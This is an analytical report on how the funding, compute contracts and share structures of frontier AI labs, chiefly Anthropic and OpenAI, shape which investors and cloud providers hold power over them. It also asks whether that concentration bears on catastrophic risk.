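# Whether AI Labs' Dependence on a Few Investors and Cloud Providers Concentrates Power in Ways That Matter for Catastrophic Risk

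## How frontier AI labs are funded and supplied, and what the worry is

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Training these models and running them for customers takes compute, which means specialised chips, the data centres around them and a lot of electricity. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, based on the prospectus the company published before selling shares to the public. Start-ups don't begin with that much money, so the labs have raised it from outside, much of it from the same companies that sell them compute.

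Critics worry that this arrangement puts a dangerous technology under the influence of a few firms. This raises two separate questions: whether money and compute give those firms power over the labs and, if so, whether that power makes a catastrophe more likely.

### The parties

OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from other companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are integrated labs, meaning that each is part of a company that owns large-scale computing. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes that xAI, Elon Musk's lab, is part of the rocket maker SpaceX. But SpaceX also supplies a rival lab by selling Anthropic access to the chips in its Colossus data centres, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

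Cloud providers rent out computing power. The largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also develop AI models. They buy chips from companies such as Nvidia and AMD, although Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips. Some chipmakers now help finance the labs. In one kind of deal, a company created for the purpose borrows money to buy chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt.

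Other investors mainly contribute money. The biggest is SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, which has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI, partly with borrowed money, for a stake of about 13%, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026). Fund managers such as Coatue and T. Rowe Price joined OpenAI's November 2026 funding round, as Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports. Members of the public can now invest in Anthropic too, since its shares began trading on the Nasdaq the same month.

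OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), which announced a $110 billion investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, said the company needs "compute, distribution, and capital." A lab could in principle get each from a different company, but Amazon and Google each provide Anthropic with all three.

### How the partnerships began

The pattern goes back to July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI was then less than four years old and had started as a non-profit. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, recalled that it was also founded as a stand against the idea that giant corporations must control powerful new technology. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) said that its research required a lot of capital for computing, and that building a product to pay for it would mean a change of focus. It would instead license some of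 its technology, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling it. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. It invested much more in January 2023, after ChatGPT had become a hit. The exclusivity later ended. Under terms that OpenAI published in October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's compute, and OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

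Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, followed a similar path with two partners instead of one. Google invested early in 2023. Anthropic then agreed to spend more than $3 billion on Google's cloud, and in October Google promised to invest up to $2 billion more. Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in September 2023. Mint's *The AI Deals Enriching Silicon Valley’s Tech Giants* reported, citing people familiar with the deal, that Anthropic had also committed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, which the announcement left out. Venture capitalists, who usually fund young companies, rarely invest such large sums and played little part.

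### The contracts, and the round trip of a dollar

The deals combine a few kinds of contract, which are easier to tell apart in an invented example. Suppose a lab called Alder has 90 million shares worth $10 each and needs $100 million. Birch, a cloud provider, is willing to supply it.

The simplest way to fund a lab is to buy an equity stake. Birch pays $100 million for 10 million new shares and now owns a tenth of Alder. Birch's stake gains value if Alder prospers, but Birch gets a vote only if its shares carry voting rights. Fortune (2026) reports that Google holds a simple equity stake of roughly 14% in Anthropic, with a contractual ceiling of 15%.

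Alternatively, Birch can lend the $100 million through a convertible note, a loan that it may later swap for shares, say at the same $10 each. Until then, Birch is a creditor and owns no shares. Suppose the share price rises to $30. The note can now be swapped for 10 million shares worth $300 million, and accounting rules make Alder record the extra $200 million as a loss, even though it has paid out no cash. In the same way, the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments accounts for $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss that Anthropic's prospectus reports for the first half of 2026.

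Birch may also want a take-or-pay commitment in return. Alder would agree to buy $20 million of computing a year for four years and pay the full amount whether or not it uses the capacity. If demand disappoints in the third year and Alder needs only $12 million worth, it still owes $20 million. Birch can plan a new data centre around such a contract because Alder bears the risk of overestimating its needs.

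The last arrangement is a sale through a cloud marketplace. A hospital that already has an account with Birch uses it to buy $100 of access to Alder's model. Birch bills the hospital, keeps a $16 fee and passes $84 to Alder. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimated that cloud companies collected a similar share, about 16 cents for every dollar of Anthropic's marketplace sales, in 2025. Anthropic argues that this is a good deal because it reaches customers the company would struggle to reach alone.

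Together, the equity stake and the take-or-pay commitment return most of Birch's hundred million dollars to Birch. For each dollar it invests, Birch receives a tenth of a share. Over four years, Alder returns 80 cents of that dollar as payment for computing, which raises the sales Birch reports for its cloud business. If supplying that computing costs Birch 50 cents in power and worn-out chips, Birch has paid out $1.50 and taken in 80 cents, so its tenth of a share has cost it 70 cents instead of a dollar. Alder has 80 cents' worth of computing and 20 cents left for salaries.

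Some cloud providers fund AI labs through circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that commits to buy from it. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using internal documents that the companies had to hand over. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) found that the labs had to spend a large portion of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. One cloud company noted that it risked little even if its partner failed, since it could resell the capacity or use it internally.

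According to the FTC, internal documents suggest that more than one company saw the investments and the cloud contracts as linked, and one company listed the large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Cloud executives had told reporters that different teams negotiate the two and that each investment must stand on its own merits, but the internal documents are better evidence here than the interviews.

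Even so, "the same money going round" describes 2023 better than 2026, at least for Anthropic. Its revenue from customers in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, well above its compute bill for the period. That doesn't show that it can pay for its commitments for future years, which run to hundreds of billions of dollars. The cloud providers' roles also still overlap, whoever pays for the chips. The prospectus describes them as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", the Hindustan Times reports.

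### How this might bear on catastrophe

Competition regulators ask how such an overlap affects prices, choice and new entrants, whereas the worry here is about catastrophic risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook survey, calls a risk catastrophic when it threatens roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. In this report, catastrophic risk covers both and means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, loss of human control over AI, or an irreversible seizure of power.

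The labs themselves warn of catastrophic risks in legal documents. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company warns AI could lead to new bioweapons and evolve beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control". Lawyers try to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely these outcomes are.

Concentrated power might contribute to a catastrophe by weakening safety decisions. Suppose Alder's testers find that a new model gives real help to someone building a pathogen, and they ask for three more months. Alder owes Birch $5 million for the quarter whether it releases the model or not, its investors expect growth, and a competitor is about to launch. The outcome then depends on whether Alder has a working check, meaning a person, body or rule able to stop or delay its decision to train or release a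 model. Grey and Segerie treat this kind of racing as an amplifier that makes other risks more likely and more severe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has drawn the opposite conclusion about money. When the company listed, he promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary", and said that a stronger financial position only strengthened that resolve, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A rich company can better afford to wait, but the promise was easy to make on the day of a record share sale, and only a delay that cost Anthropic money would test it.

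Another route is a seizure of power, in which a small group uses advanced AI that works as intended to take control of one or more countries. The group might be the heads of a lab, a supplier, or a government that commands both. Concentration matters because fewer people have to agree to the plan, and fewer people outside it have comparable systems with which to resist.

The remaining route is long-run lock-in, where nobody can change the distribution of power, or the set of values in force, for a very long time. Lock-in may follow a seizure of power, but a society could also reach it through many small, legal steps that each looked harmless. Not every seizure leads to lock-in, since a regime that takes power by force may fall within a decade.

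People in this debate use "lock-in" to mean three different things. Vendor lock-in means that switching suppliers is expensive. A lab has this problem if it has written its software for one cloud provider's chips and signed for four years of capacity, and the FTC lists both contracts and technical barriers as things that could make it harder for labs to change clouds. Entrenchment is a market position that rivals cannot realistically overturn. Long-run lock-in concerns how a whole society is organized. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next, because a lab could be stuck with its provider until its contract runs out and lose its customers to a better model in the meantime, and a company could dominate its market for a generation without threatening anyone's political freedom.

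### The argument and its rival

The case for worry runs as follows:

1. The leading labs depend on a few suppliers of money, compute and access to customers.
2. This dependence gives the suppliers power over the labs.
3. The market for the most capable AI will stay in few hands.
4. Power in so few hands weakens the checks on dangerous development, or lets a few people take lasting power.

If all four hold, the way the labs pay for their work makes a catastrophe more likely.

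The second premise needs care because dependence is different from power. A company's dependence on a supplier is how much it needs what the supplier provides and how hard that would be to get elsewhere. Power over a company can be control, the legal right to decide what it does, or leverage, the ability to change its decisions by threatening to withhold something it needs. A supplier with a single very large customer may have no leverage. If the premise is false, power may still be concentrated among the people who run the labs rather than spread among the public. Anthropic's seven co-founders, for example, together hold 50.1% of the votes, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

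The opposing view is that the suppliers compete hard with one another, that none of them controls an independent lab, and that having fewer developers might even be safer. The early history gives the first claim some support, since Microsoft lost its exclusive hold on OpenAI and Anthropic was buying from two competing clouds within its first few years. On the second claim, Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, complains that the technology giants now own large parts of the labs but grants that the stakes are not controlling ones. He speculates that the giants stop short of control only to avoid raising red flags. Axios considers a winner-take-all market unlikely because big investors will spread their money across the sector, but a fund can hold shares in several labs while one of them pulls far ahead.

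The claim that fewer developers might be safer has backing from inside the industry. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, Anthropic has said that it needs to concentrate control and capital in fewer hands to reduce AI's risks. Anthropic has an obvious interest in being one of the few, but the reasoning could still be right, because a handful of labs may find it easier to agree on a pause than fifty would. However, the claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the rival view, since anyone who believes that fewer developers are safer has little reason to welcome suppliers competing to fund more of them.

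## How dependent the labs are on their investors and suppliers

The case for worry starts from the claim that the leading labs depend on a few suppliers of money, compute and access to customers. Every company buys things from somebody, so judging this claim requires a way to tell heavy dependence from ordinary trade. The sociologist Richard Emerson offered one in his 1962 article *Power-Dependence Relations*, where he argued that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, which grows with B's need for what A provides and shrinks as B gains alternatives.

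Alder, the invented lab, needs $20 million of computing a year and gets all of it from Birch. If another provider, Cedar, offers identical machines for $22 million, Birch can't demand much, because Alder would switch and pay the extra $2 million rather than accept anything worse. If Cedar's machines instead use a different kind of chip, and Alder's engineers would need a year to rewrite their software for it, Birch can demand much more. Alder needs computing just as badly in both cases, but in the second it has no good alternative.

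Emerson's equation also applies in reverse. Birch needs Alder's money, so Alder has some power over Birch. Emerson didn't think the two amounts of power cancel out, since two parties that badly need each other can each affect the other a great deal even when neither is more powerful. By "power" he also meant only the potential to influence someone. Using it as leverage requires a credible threat, and a supplier that would ruin itself by cutting off its customer will struggle to make one.

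A lab can be in a strong position for one input and a weak one for another, so it makes sense to look at capital, compute and sales separately.

### Anthropic's partners

Anthropic is the best-documented case because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares. It filed the first public version on 26 October 2026 and amended it several times in November. It listed on 19 November at $83 a share and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

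Some figures changed between versions of the filing, so the dates matter. The stakes below and the commitments to Amazon and Google come from the final prospectus, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. The Microsoft commitment comes from the 10 November amendment, as reported in TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*. Broadcom's leases come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, which covers the October filing, and SpaceX's terms come from Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

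| Partner | Stake after the listing | Convertible notes | Compute commitment | Role in sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 14.6%, non-voting | Converting all of them would lift the stake to 23.6% | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Sells Claude through its cloud |
| Google | 13.4%, non-voting | Part of the stake comes from converted notes | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Sells Claude through its cloud |
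| Microsoft | Undisclosed, below 5% | None reported | $47.2 billion to $49.2 billion, November 2026 to 2033 | Sells Claude through its cloud |
| Broadcom | Undisclosed, below 5% | Anthropic may issue it up to $42 billion | $161.2 billion of equipment leases | None |
| SpaceX | None reported | None reported | Up to $120.5 billion, to 2029; either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | None |
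| Nvidia | Undisclosed, below 5%; agreed to buy $10 billion of shares at the listing | None reported | None reported; its chips reach Anthropic through SpaceX and others | None |

Amazon could have taken a larger stake in Anthropic. The notes it bought in 2023 and 2024 convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Amazon converted only some of them because its agreement with Anthropic caps its stake at 12%. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon has the right to waive that cap but chose not to.

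Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the shares outstanding, above the 12% cap. The most likely explanation is that the cap is measured against every share that could exist, including those from unconverted notes and staff awards. Amazon holds less than 11% of that larger total.

### Capital

Anthropic has committed to spend far more money than it holds. By 10 November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that half of the total, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September,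 according to The Tech Portal. Its third-quarter revenue was just under $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate.

Not all of the $900.9 billion is firmly committed. When the total stood at $895.4 billion on 2 November, about $213.8 billion of it came with termination rights or depended on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that the total leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects it may pay under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount.

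Anthropic needs more money than it used to, but it also has more potential investors and can now sell shares without asking Amazon or Google to buy them. In 2023 the cloud providers were almost the only investors willing to put in as much as it needed. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that since then the investment firm ICONIQ Capital has invested $6 billion, the fund manager Coatue $4.75 billion and GIC, a Singaporean state fund, $4.5 billion. At the listing, seven technology companies bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public one, with Google and Nvidia agreeing to take $10 billion each. But other buyers supplied the $81.3 billion in the public offering, or about three quarters of the combined amount.

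When Anthropic borrows, however, its suppliers guarantee some of its biggest debts. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are funding the $63 billion Broadcom-backed leasing deal for chips and networking equipment, announced on 26 October. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers any shortfall between what the equipment sells for and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion to bring the lenders up to $29 billion, and the lenders would lose the remaining $11 billion. Without the guarantee, they would presumably charge more or lend less.

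Broadcom has also agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes, which Anthropic can use to cover its quarterly lease payments. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. Anthropic would therefore depend on its supplier most heavily, and on the worst terms, when its business was doing badly and other lenders were getting nervous. Google and AMD also tie some of their funding to Anthropic's leases or to the installation of their own equipment. Anthropic says that money from the listing could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and its sources of funding, which suggests that the supplier deals restrict both.

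### Compute

The labs' need for compute is close to absolute. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that staying at the frontier is "substantially dependent on our ability to secure compute", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. Tom Brown, who runs compute at the company, called it "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress". People with knowledge of Anthropic's plans told the newspaper that the company expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power this year, enough to power every home in Chicago, and wants to double that next year.

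The company looks well protected because it has many suppliers. It has signed dozens of contracts, including with former cryptocurrency miners and data centre start-ups. Its minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $278.5 billion, or 31% of the $900.9 billion total. Its leases of Broadcom equipment are bigger than its commitment to any one cloud provider.

But having many existing contracts doesn't show that Anthropic could get more compute from someone else when it needed to, which is what matters for dependence. In the third quarter of 2026, customers wanted more than Anthropic's long-term contracts could supply, so it bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term commitments. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic's statement that this "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity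 under its multi-year deals. An operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third, although a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations also contributed. So Anthropic could get compute elsewhere, but only at a price that helped wipe out its profit. If a large supplier had withdrawn at the same time, the price would have been even higher, or the capacity might not have existed.

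Leaving a supplier is harder than adding one. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic says that moving its workloads to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its use of compute less efficient. Its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay commitments, meaning it must pay for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it, and it can cancel them only if the provider commits a serious breach, according to Infobae. The SpaceX contracts are much looser. The periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. This protects Anthropic from overpaying but also means it could lose the machines.

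Another problem with smaller suppliers is that their data centres may not get built. Lambda, a company that rents out AI computing, failed to secure the lease on a facility by the agreed deadline. Either side can now cancel $34.9 billion of Anthropic's $41.3 billion contract with it, TNOnline reports. Neither has done so, and Anthropic says it doesn't currently intend to. But Lambda still hasn't leased the building, so Anthropic can rely less on this contract than on a cloud that is already running.

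Some suppliers also rely on the same technology, which a count of suppliers doesn't show. Broadcom produces the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs, so Anthropic can still depend on Google when it contracts with Broadcom. SpaceX rents out Nvidia chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. (TSMC), which manufactures advanced chips for most of the industry, has at times been unable to meet demand, according to Anthropic. Switching cloud providers doesn't relieve a shortage at TSMC.

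Anthropic would depend less on cloud providers if it owned its machines, but it owns very few. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, the company now leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated buildings that others operate for it. This makes it less reliant on the big cloud providers and more reliant on landlords, power companies and lenders. That is probably an improvement because there are more landlords than big cloud providers, though moving out of a dedicated building is also slow.

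### Sales

Anthropic's dependence on cloud providers for sales grew fast and may now be shrinking. Cloud marketplaces accounted for 11% of its revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The October filing put the share at 48% for the first half of 2026. The November figure, for the first nine months, was 44%, which implies a share of about 40% in the third quarter alone. The share has stopped rising for now, but one quarter is too little data to show a lasting decline.

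The share of Anthropic's revenue that comes through the clouds is a poor measure of what it would lose without them. A hospital that buys Claude through its Amazon account could open an account with Anthropic instead. Some customers would do this, and others would take whatever model Amazon offered in Claude's place, because their budgets and security approvals already run through Amazon. Nobody outside the companies knows the proportions. The 44% is therefore an upper limit on the revenue the clouds could take away, reached only if all three acted together and no customer switched to buying directly from Anthropic.

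The cloud providers have subtler options than removing Claude. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its partners may favour their own models and that they have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". A marketplace owner that knows what a rival charges each customer can undercut it without breaking any contract. Anthropic still sells through them, even though the fees it paid to channel partners, which include the cloud providers, rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. This suggests it thinks that not selling through them would be worse.

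### OpenAI

OpenAI has raised more from its partners and promised them similar sums. It put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27% when it restructured in October 2025, though later share sales will have reduced that. SoftBank holds about 13%. *Scaling AI for everyone* announced a $110 billion round, to which Amazon pledged $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. As of November 2026, OpenAI was still raising money privately, so it couldn't sell shares on a stock exchange, an option Anthropic gained that month. But fund managers joined OpenAI's latest round, so it isn't limited to raising money from its suppliers either.

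OpenAI's compute commitments are at least as large as Anthropic's commitments to the big clouds. Besides the $250 billion it promised Microsoft, OpenAI announced a partnership with the software and cloud company Oracle in September 2025 that it valued at more than $300 billion over five years. It also signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon in November 2025 and expanded it by $100 billion in February 2026. These figures deserve less confidence than Anthropic's because they come from announcements rather than a prospectus. A prospectus has to describe the important terms, and a company that misleads investors in one faces legal liability. An announcement can leave out exit clauses, which can matter a great deal, as the SpaceX contracts show.

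OpenAI is in a better position on sales because it sells ChatGPT subscriptions directly to consumers, who don't need a cloud account. Its position on compute is not obviously better. It once had to buy all its compute from Microsoft and now has several large suppliers, but each contract is so big that few other companies could take one over.

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both labs. A lab that falls out with one of them can go to another, but few companies can help at this scale.

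### What the suppliers need from the labs

The suppliers have also come to rely on the labs. Cloud companies report a backlog of sales they have contracted but not yet delivered. Microsoft told investors that its commercial backlog was $625 billion at the end of December 2025 and that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of it. Oracle reported a backlog of $523 billion at the end of November 2025. If OpenAI's valuation of its partnership with Oracle is right, the partnership made up more than half of that backlog.

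At the end of 2025, Amazon's cloud backlog was $244 billion and Google's was $240 billion. Neither company split its total by customer. Anthropic's current minimum commitments equal 45% of Amazon's total and 51% of Google's. Its share of the current backlogs must be lower, because new contracts, including its own, have since been added. OpenAI's $138 billion of agreements with Amazon raise the labs' combined share of Amazon's backlog.

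SpaceX may be the most exposed. In its accounts for the third quarter of 2026, it attributed 34.5% of its revenue to an unnamed "Customer B". IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* cites a Bloomberg report, based on a person familiar with the matter, that this customer was Anthropic. In February Elon Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", and in May Anthropic announced that it would rent all of his Colossus 1 data centre. Each company gets something it badly wants from a competitor, but could lose that arrangement within months.

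Amazon and Google also depend on Anthropic as shareholders. Amazon's accounts for January to September 2026 include $62.9 billion of gains on its private investments, most of it from Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg. But at the prices Anthropic was proposing before its listing, the stake was worth only about 5% of Amazon's market value, and Google's stake was worth about 4% of that of its parent, Alphabet. Losing the stake would hurt Amazon, but far less than losing Amazon's data centres would hurt Anthropic, which could be left unable to serve its customers.

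A large backlog is also a weaker form of dependence than it appears. Under Emerson's test, a supplier is less dependent when it has other uses for the capacity, and when compute is scarce it can rent the machines to somebody else. One cloud company made this point in internal documents that the FTC studied. The high price of short-term compute in the third quarter suggests that it was scarce in 2026. In a glut, the same contracts would make the clouds anxious to keep their biggest customers happy. A supplier also needs Anthropic more if it holds TPUs rather than Nvidia chips. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA argues that TPUs would be the harder of the two to lease to a new customer, because fewer customers can use them, UA.News reports.

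The balance of power between lab and supplier can therefore shift with the market even if nobody rewrites a contract. For now it seems to favour the large clouds over the labs, and the labs over smaller suppliers, such as the data centre builders who borrow against a lab's promise to pay.

### A lab that needs no outside cloud

Google DeepMind has few of these problems. Its parent designs its own AI chips, runs its own data centres and can pay for both out of profits from its other businesses. It can also reach customers through its own products, such as its search engine and cloud. Google still needs Broadcom to produce its chips, but by Emerson's test DeepMind depends on other companies far less than Anthropic does.

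DeepMind depends less on outside investors and suppliers than Anthropic does, but power over it is more concentrated. Google alone decides how much money DeepMind gets, which chips it uses, what it trains and where the results appear. For Anthropic, those decisions involve several companies with different interests. If Google refuses to sell Anthropic more chips, Anthropic can turn to Amazon. DeepMind has no such option, because Google controls it and doesn't need leverage. Google also supplies and part-owns Anthropic, so it has influence over two of the leading labs while depending on outsiders less than either of them.

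Dependence is a relationship between two parties, while concentration is how few parties control the money, the machines and the decisions. They can move in opposite directions. If Birch bought Alder outright, Alder would no longer depend on an outside supplier, but one board would make the decisions that two used to make. If instead fifty small labs each rented from a different small cloud provider under contracts they couldn't leave, each lab would be highly dependent, but nobody would have much power over the industry.

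Encouraging labs to build their own data centres, or letting a cloud provider buy a lab, would make labs less dependent but could easily leave power in fewer hands.

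## Whether investors legally control the labs

Google owns DeepMind outright, so it decides what DeepMind does. Amazon and Google own only parts of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. Whether a part-owner has similar control depends on its votes, board seats and contracts. Countries set different thresholds for legal control, so the same stake can count as control in one country but not in another.

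### The tests regulators use

The simplest test of legal control is whether an investor holds a majority of the votes. If Birch holds 51 of Alder's 100 voting shares, it can elect Alder's directors, who appoint the chief executive. American rules on notifying mergers treat a buyer as controlling a company if it holds at least half of the voting shares or has a contractual right to name at least half of the directors. Non-voting shares don't count, so Birch could own 60% of Alder's value in such shares and still be unable to elect a single director.

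The European Union asks whether one company can exercise "decisive influence" over another on a lasting basis. Birch might meet this test with 30% of the votes if it can veto Alder's budget or senior appointments, or if the other shareholders are so scattered that they rarely outvote it.

The United Kingdom has the lowest threshold of the three. Its merger law recognises a controlling interest, de facto control (being able to dictate a company's policy without a majority) and "material influence", the ability to affect that policy in a way that matters. The regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), generally presumes material influence when a stake carries more than 25% of the votes, because that is enough to block special resolutions, which need a 75% majority. It may examine a stake of 15% or more and, occasionally, a smaller one. It also considers board seats and commercial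 ties, since a company that can't operate without one supplier may defer to it.

American competition law can also apply to stakes that give no control. The Clayton Act forbids buying shares where the effect may be to substantially lessen competition, so a cloud provider could face a challenge even over a small holding.

All of these rules exist to protect competition. Regulators use them to determine who steers a company's commercial policy, which would include when it releases a product, but not to determine who could stop a dangerous model.

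### What the FTC found in the contracts

The FTC staff study of January 2025 is the best source on the partners' private agreements, although its confidential evidence only runs to September 2024. The FTC reported that Microsoft, Amazon and Google held "consultation, control, and exclusivity rights" over their partner labs, to varying degrees. A consultation right obliges a lab to ask for its partner's view before certain decisions, but the lab can ignore the advice. An exclusivity right is stronger because it stops the lab from making some deals with anyone else. More than one of the partnerships restricted how the lab could work with other clouds or companies. Staff aggregated many of their findings, so it is hard to tell how far any one provider's rights went.

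The requirement to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud limits how a lab can use the money, but it doesn't give the investor a vote on the lab's other decisions.

According to the FTC, the cloud providers also learned about the labs' models, development methods, and confidential plans for jointly designed chips, and saw figures on customers' usage and revenue. One provider described the information it received as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". Another wrote that a partnership would teach it how to refine such models sooner than if it waited for its own to mature. Knowing a lab's plans would help a provider negotiate, though it doesn't amount to control either. For example, a provider that knows a lab will run out of computing in March knows when to ask for better terms.

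All five commissioners voted to publish the study, but two, both Republicans, objected to its fifth section, where staff discussed how the partnerships might affect competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that section speculation and advised readers to skip it or to read it "with tremendous skepticism". The study took less than a year and covered only three partnerships between five companies, and staff themselves wrote that the effect on competition was beyond the study's scope.

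Ferguson was right to object to the forecasts, because terms from three contracts can't show what will happen to an industry, and some of the restrictions loosened soon afterwards. But his objection doesn't apply to the contract terms themselves, and he praised the study for bringing them to light. Ferguson, who became the FTC's chair three days later, also thought the subject was important. He wanted the agency to make sure that large technology companies "do not control AI innovators in order to blunt any potential competitive threats".

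### What British and European regulators decided

The CMA examined the same three partnerships and did not open a full merger investigation into any of them. Its reasons differed so much between cases that the three decisions shouldn't be read as one verdict.

In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) dropped the Amazon–Anthropic case without having to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. The CMA could review the deal only if Anthropic's UK turnover exceeded £70 million or the two companies together had at least a 25% share of a relevant supply, and neither condition was met.

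Two months later the CMA did answer that question for Google, and found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. Google's shares carried no votes, it had no board seat, and Anthropic remained free to buy computing from other clouds and to sell its models through them.

In March 2025, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The deadline for challenging the 2019 deal had passed years earlier, but British law allows a new review when a company moves up from material influence to de facto control. The CMA spent more than a year considering whether Microsoft had done so. It decided that Microsoft had not, partly because OpenAI had become less reliant on it for compute after Microsoft loosened its exclusive rights in January 2025.

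Germany's competition authority had reached a similar view in November 2023. It thought Microsoft had gained significant influence over OpenAI in 2019, but it couldn't review the deal because OpenAI did too little business in Germany at the time. The European Commission applied its higher threshold and concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. It then began asking about the exclusivity clauses under ordinary competition law.

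The regulators found that Google did not have influence over Anthropic, did not decide whether Amazon did, and found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it. In the two years since the Google decision, Anthropic has made its far larger compute commitment to Google. Under the British test, a commercial tie of that size could count as influence even though Google still has no votes.

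### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic designed its share structure to keep its partners from voting. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that began its stock market listing, describes five classes of stock, some with a claim on the company's value and others with only votes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, and the founders personally | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
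| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

Amazon and Google can't vote their Class N shares, which rise and fall in value like other shares. If either company sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert to Class A shares and gain voting rights. Each company can therefore sell its stake for what a voting stake would fetch.

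Even the new votes would change little while the founders' share exists. That share always carries 50.1% of the vote, however many Class A shares Anthropic issues, so the founders' company could defeat a proposal that every Class A holder supported.

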